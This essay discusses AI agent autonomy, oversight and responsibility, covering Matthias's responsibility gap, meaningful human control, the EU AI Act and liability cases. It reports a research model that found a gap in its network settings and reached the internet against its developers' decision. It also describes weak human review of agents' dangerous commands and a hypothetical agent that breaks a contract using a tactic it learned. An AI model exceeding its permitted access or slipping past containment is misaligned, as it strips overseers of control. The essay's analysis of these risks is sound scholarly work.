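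Part of the disagreement over "Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" comes from the paper's two descriptions of "fully autonomous". On its scale, an agent reaches this fifth and highest level if the model creates and runs new code, which would include a programming agent whose user approves every command. Elsewhere, the paper uses the term for a system that can do this "beyond predefined constraints". The argument against building the second kind is much stronger, but it does not apply to most agents at the fifth level.

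### Permissions and reversibility

A critic could agree that control matters but argue that the level of autonomy doesn't determine the risk, because the risk also depends on what an agent has permission to touch and whether anyone can undo its mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues themselves warn that an agent with access to a bank account could empty it. The agent would need only a payment tool to do this, which puts it at the third level. A programming agent at the fifth level might do less harm if it worked on a copy of some files, with no network connection and a backup of everything.

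Suppose the programming agent makes 1,000 changes, of which 1 per cent are wrong, and undoing each mistake loses 1 point. The expected loss is 10 points. If the payment agent makes 1,000 payments, of which 0.1 per cent are wrong, and each mistake permanently loses 500 points, the expected loss is 500 points. The payment agent, which is two levels lower, makes a tenth as many mistakes, but its expected loss is 50 times as large.

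OpenAI's advice to developers who use GPT-6.2 relies on the same distinction. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, the suggested instructions tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, report them and keep working, but to check with the user before doing anything irreversible or destructive. This division is sensible, but because it is an instruction to the model, it works only if the model recognises which actions are irreversible and follows the instruction. A permission that a separate program enforces does not depend on either.

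Defenders of the argument against full autonomy can answer that a capable agent may also bypass its permissions. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model found a gap in its network settings during training and sent questions to a public chatbot, although its developers had decided in advance that it should have no internet access. According to Mint, the model was not GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and, Bloomberg reports, resumed it only after cutting off their internet access.

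This reply is good, but it supports a narrower claim than the third premise. Greater autonomy is most dangerous when it helps an agent escape the limits that would otherwise contain its mistakes. The programming agent in the example is safe only while its files are copies and its network connection is off. When an agent can search for gaps in those safeguards, its developers have to count the chance that it finds one as part of the risk.

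### When human control fails

The argument also assumes that people make reasonably good use of the control they keep. In the September incident, a monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but according to Mint the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. Human testers of Claude Code blocked fewer than one in seven of the dangerous commands they saw. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that mood, hunger and lack of sleep make people inconsistent, but they raise this when listing the possible benefits of agents and do not count it against human oversight.

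A poor reviewer can do more harm than good. Suppose an agent gets 2 per cent of its actions wrong, and a reviewer blocks 20 per cent of the wrong actions and 2 per cent of the right ones. In 1,000 actions, the reviewer stops 4 of the 20 mistakes but blocks about 20 right actions. Even ignoring the reviewer's time, the review is worthwhile only if a mistake does at least five times as much harm as blocking a right action. That is unlikely for the wording of a draft email but very likely for a payment or a medical dose.

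Mitchell and colleagues support human control with an example from 1980, when computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. A mistaken launch would have been irreversible and catastrophic, so even an unreliable human check would have been worth having. But the people in 1980 had a second source of information and enough time to consult it, whereas someone who has to approve dozens of an agent's commands in an afternoon often has only the agent's description of what each command will do.

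## Who answers for an agent that learns and acts alone

When an agent makes a mistake that neither its safeguards nor its supervisors prevent, somebody may have to explain it, pay for the damage and stop it from happening again. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes looking back to decide who was at fault from looking ahead to decide what somebody ought to do. The answers can differ, since a person may have a duty to repair damage they did not cause.

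Suppose a bakery uses a language-model agent to buy its flour. The agent's weights are frozen, but it keeps a file of notes. In spring, it discovers that it can save money by ordering from three suppliers, waiting for late discounts and then cancelling the two more expensive orders. These suppliers allow free cancellation, and the agent records the tactic in its notes. In June, it tries the tactic with a mill whose contract forbids cancelling within 48 hours of delivery. The mill has already ground the flour and loses $1,500. The bakery's owner didn't know about the tactic, and the company that developed the agent had never thought of it.

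### The responsibility gap

With an ordinary machine, it is usually clear who is responsible. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), gives the example of a candle. If somebody uses a candle in the normal way and burns down their house, they are responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. An operating manual, whether written or implied, describes what the machine will do and so passes control from the manufacturer to the user.

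Matthias argues that this arrangement fails for machines that learn while in use:

1. It is just to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives.
2. The manufacturer of a learning machine cannot predict what it will do in a particular situation, because experience changes the rules it follows.
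3. The user often cannot supervise it either. It may have information the user lacks, act too fast, or do a job for which no human expert is available.
4. For a growing class of machine actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be justly held responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is a robot pet that learns to save its battery by galloping, then runs into a child. The manufacturer did not program it to gallop, and the parents only switched it on. The manufacturer also cannot promise to remove all such errors before sale, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias thinks society will not give up these machines, so it has to find another way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

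The bakery seems to fit this argument well, because the developer did not write the tactic and the owner did not order it. But the second premise is weaker than it looks, because a developer can foresee that mistakes will happen without being able to predict each one. If a developer sells 10,000 purchasing agents and one in 100 will break a contract, the developer should expect about 100 breaches, even without knowing which customers will be affected.

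Matthias rejects statistical knowledge of this kind because it guarantees nothing about any one machine. That is true, but people often have to answer for risks they can foresee only statistically. A restaurant that knows one in 100 of its meals will make somebody ill cannot excuse itself by saying it did not know whose meal it would be.

### Answering for the decision to use it

Several replies to Matthias therefore look at earlier decisions. *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* points out that if people release agents for which no human can fairly be called responsible, they will have chosen to trust particular learning algorithms and to do without social practices that make somebody responsible.

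Matthias partly anticipates this reply in a footnote. He concedes that the maker of a learning elevator might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning of the dangers, but he calls this a different point and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. The bakery had an alternative, since a person could have bought the flour, or the developer could have made the agent ask before it cancelled anything.

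However, blame for releasing an agent is not quite the same as blame for what it did. Suppose the developer had tested the agent carefully, warned its customers and blocked every kind of breach it could reasonably think of. Releasing the agent might then have been right, and nobody would deserve blame when it broke a contract in some new way. Other technology also fails without anyone being to blame. Matthias writes that when a remotely controlled Mars vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm, society treats the loss as an accident and shares the cost. His argument shows that learning machines may cause more such accidents, but not that every surprising action is an accident.

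### Designing for meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, ask how designers could prevent the gap. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many governments wanted people to keep control over the use of force but nobody had a detailed account of what that meant. Having a person "in the loop" is not enough, because somebody who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on takes part in the process but has little control over it.

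Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, people control an action in the sense needed for responsibility if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. For example, someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has made the toss their own way of deciding, so they cannot blame the coin for the result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory from a single mind to a system of people and machines, and derive two conditions.

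The "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts. A good record does not establish this, so one has to ask what the system would do if the reasons or the facts were different. In one example, an image classifier seems to tell wolves from huskies, but it has learned to look for snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would call a husky in the snow a wolf.

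The bakery's agent fails this test. It would have cancelled the mill's order whether or not the contract allowed it, because it was responding to the price and not to the bakery's promise. Its earlier cancellations were harmless only because those suppliers happened to permit them. The developer could fix this by adding a separate program that checks each contract's cancellation terms and blocks any cancellation that would break them.

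The "tracing" condition requires that the outcome can be traced to at least one person involved in designing or using the system. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely at the moment of a crash, but is responsible for having decided earlier to drink and drive. Similarly, a pilot should check before a flight whether the aircraft's systems will allow them to do what they ought to do in an emergency. If the pilot has made reasonable checks and the system still makes this impossible, responsibility may lie with the people who designed or maintain it.

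For the bakery, tracing means finding someone who understood, or should have understood, that the agent's notes could lead it to reuse a tactic from one supplier on another. The owner may never have heard of the notes. The developer built them and so is the more natural candidate, unless the developer had explained the risk and the owner ignored it.

The two conditions are more useful for building an agent than for assigning blame afterwards. A developer can use them to decide what to provide, but they do not by themselves determine who should have noticed if an agent satisfies neither. An agent that learns may stop tracking the right reasons after its developer has tested it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also acknowledge that their conditions do not make a system good; a system could be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends.

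### Accountable but not responsible

Matthias looks for a person to hold responsible. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argue that a machine can be a moral agent without having free will, mental states or responsibility. They require three properties of any agent:

- interactivity: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state
- autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus
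- adaptability: it can change the "transition rules" by which its state changes.

This kind of autonomy demands so little that even a clock has it. Adaptability is closer to learning, but the definition does not require the agent to improve at anything.

Whether something has these properties depends on what one chooses to observe, which Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction. They illustrate this with Menace, a machine that Donald Michie made from matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. It had about 300 boxes, one for each position it might face, and each box held coloured beads for the possible moves. To choose a move, the operator drew a bead at random from the box for the current position. After a win, the operator added beads for the moves Menace had made, and after a loss removed some.

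Someone who watches Menace play one game sees no adaptation. Over many games, Menace loses less often and seems to change its rules, so at this level it is an agent. Someone who can also look inside the boxes sees a fixed procedure for adding and removing beads, so at this level Menace is not adaptable and therefore not an agent. Smith and colleagues made a similar point when they called the change in a learning program's behaviour illusory.

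Floridi and Sanders call an agent a moral agent if its actions can cause good or evil. It is good if all its actions stay within a threshold that people have set, and evil if any action crosses it. The threshold for the purchasing agent might be that it never breaks a contract. When the agent crossed it in June, it became accountable for the breach, meaning it was the source of the harm. It would be responsible, and praise or blame would be appropriate, only if it also had the right kind of intention. Oedipus, who unknowingly killed his father, was accountable for the death but not responsible for it.

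With this distinction, we can say that the agent did something bad without pretending that it deserves punishment. The bakery can correct the agent's notes, disconnect it or delete it, as with any faulty program. But calling a person "accountable" usually also means that they can be made to explain themselves and put things right. The purchasing agent has no money to compensate the mill, so calling it accountable leaves open who will.

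The dependence on a level of abstraction is also awkward here. The bakery's owner sees only orders and cancellations, so to her the agent has changed its rules. The developer sees frozen weights applied to a growing file of text, much like the open matchboxes. It would be strange if the agent stopped being accountable when somebody opened the file. Floridi and Sanders can answer that some levels suit a given purpose better than others, but that leaves open which level suits assigning blame.

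### What the designer still owes

In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) use this method to reach a different conclusion. They distinguish the user's view from the designer's, and imagine an agent controlled by a table. If nothing can modify the table, the agent is not a moral agent from the designer's view, and the designer is fully responsible for what it does. If the agent can rewrite the whole table, the designer still "retains strong moral responsibility", even if the agent can learn and form intentions well enough to meet Floridi and Sanders's criteria.

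The purchasing agent is somewhere in between, because it can change its notes but not its weights. For Matthias, each step towards a fully modifiable table takes control away from the designer and so weakens the case for holding the designer responsible. Grodzinsky and colleagues think the designer keeps much of the responsibility. The disagreement depends on whether losing control excuses people who chose to lose it. It does not excuse a drunk driver, and although a developer may have a much better reason for letting an agent learn than the driver had for drinking, that is a reason to judge the developer less harshly, and the developer is still responsible for the decision.

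A developer's duties arguably grow with an agent's power to change itself. The developer of a fixed agent can do most of the necessary checking before selling it. If the agent can rewrite its notes, the developer also has to limit what the notes can affect, watch for new tactics and give customers a way to reverse them. If it can rewrite its own code, the developer has to protect those limits too. If the developer has done all this, their share of the blame for any particular mistake might still shrink as the agent gains experience elsewhere.

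Thoma (2022) writes in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that an artificial agent that is not responsible for itself acts on somebody's behalf, but it may be unclear whether it acts for the user or for somebody who controls many agents at once, such as the designer or a regulator. The answer affects how much risk the agent should take.

Suppose the cancellation tactic saves a bakery $100 in 95 per cent of cases, and in the other 5 per cent breaks a contract and loses it $1,500. The average gain is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,500 = $20. If the developer's customers use the tactic 10,000 times between them, and the losses are independent, they will almost certainly gain overall, by about $200,000. But a bakery that uses it 20 times has a 26 per cent chance of at least two losses, which would leave it at least $1,200 worse off. (These sums leave out the suppliers' losses, and whether it is acceptable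 to gamble with a contract at all.)

A cautious owner could reasonably refuse a gamble that looks attractive to the developer. Thoma notes that it seems unfair to hold users responsible for choices they had no power over and that make sense only across many cases. If the developer built the agent to maximise average gain and gave the owner no way to make it more cautious, that is a reason to put more of the responsibility on the developer.

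### The same words in European law

The EU's AI Act uses the terms "autonomy" and "adaptiveness" to define which systems it covers, not to assign blame. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy", "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions.

The European Commission explained these terms in non-binding guidelines in February 2025. Autonomy means some degree of independence from human involvement. The definition excludes systems that work only under full manual control, but a system can qualify even if a person has to supply every input, as long as nobody specifies the output exactly. A language model that drafts an email on request is therefore autonomous enough to qualify, although it would be at the bottom of Mitchell and colleagues'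 scale.

Adaptiveness is a system's ability to learn and change its behaviour during use, so that the same input may later produce a different result. The guidelines treat it as optional because the definition says only that a system "may" have it. This also makes practical sense, because a program that screens job applications could treat thousands of people unfairly without learning anything after its release. If adaptiveness were required, a developer could avoid the Act by freezing the system's weights. The purchasing agent appears to be adaptive in the legal sense, since its notes change how it responds to the same prices.

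The definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which the EU largely adopted, states in a separate sentence that AI systems vary in their autonomy and their adaptiveness after deployment, so neither property is clearly a condition for being an AI system. The OECD's explanatory memorandum of 2024 describes autonomy as the degree to which a system can "learn or act without human involvement", so a system that learns unaided counts as more autonomous as well as more adaptive. The Commission's guidelines treat autonomy and adaptiveness as separate properties.

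Both definitions are much broader than the philosophical ones, which suits their purpose. A scripted trading program probably still falls outside the Act, even though it places orders without needing approval, because it follows rules that people wrote and infers nothing.

Article 14 of the Act also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

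This comes close to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's demand for more than a person in the loop, but knowing about over-reliance may not do much to prevent it. The human testers of Claude Code presumably knew that some commands might be dangerous, and they still let most of the dangerous ones through.

The duty was due to apply to many high-risk systems from August 2026. The amendments of July 2026 delayed it to 2 December 2027 for systems with listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts. An agent that buys flour would probably not be high-risk, so the bakery could let it work unsupervised without breaching Article 14.

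### Who pays the mill

The mill can recover its $1,500 without solving the responsibility gap. Its contract is with the bakery, and in most legal systems a business that breaks a contract has to compensate the other party even if nobody at the business was at fault. Matthias deliberately discusses moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that some kinds of legal liability require only a causal connection, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge and intention.

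The bakery could not easily blame the agent instead. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger complained to a Canadian tribunal that the airline's chatbot had misinformed him about discounts for bereaved travellers. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages. The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply equally to a purchasing agent.

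The law is less settled when a case depends on what someone knew. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that two programs had made at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether one side had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake, the court looked at what its programmer had known and intended when writing the program. That worked because the program followed fixed rules. If a purchasing agent had learned to exploit a supplier's mistakes, its programmers might never have thought of the tactic, in which case the court would face Matthias's gap.

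European law is moving towards holding manufacturers liable for physical harm caused by what their products learn. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Courts deciding whether a product was defective must consider its ability to keep learning after sale. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The parents of the child injured by Matthias's robot pet would still have to show that the robot was defective, but the manufacturer could not escape liability merely because the robot had taught itself to gallop.

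The directive would not help the mill, because only individuals can claim under it, and not for purely financial losses. (In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI.) Once the bakery has paid, it could try to recover the money from the developer, but its success would depend largely on their contract. Software companies often limit their liability by contract, so the bakery might bear most of the loss even if the developer could have prevented the breach more easily.
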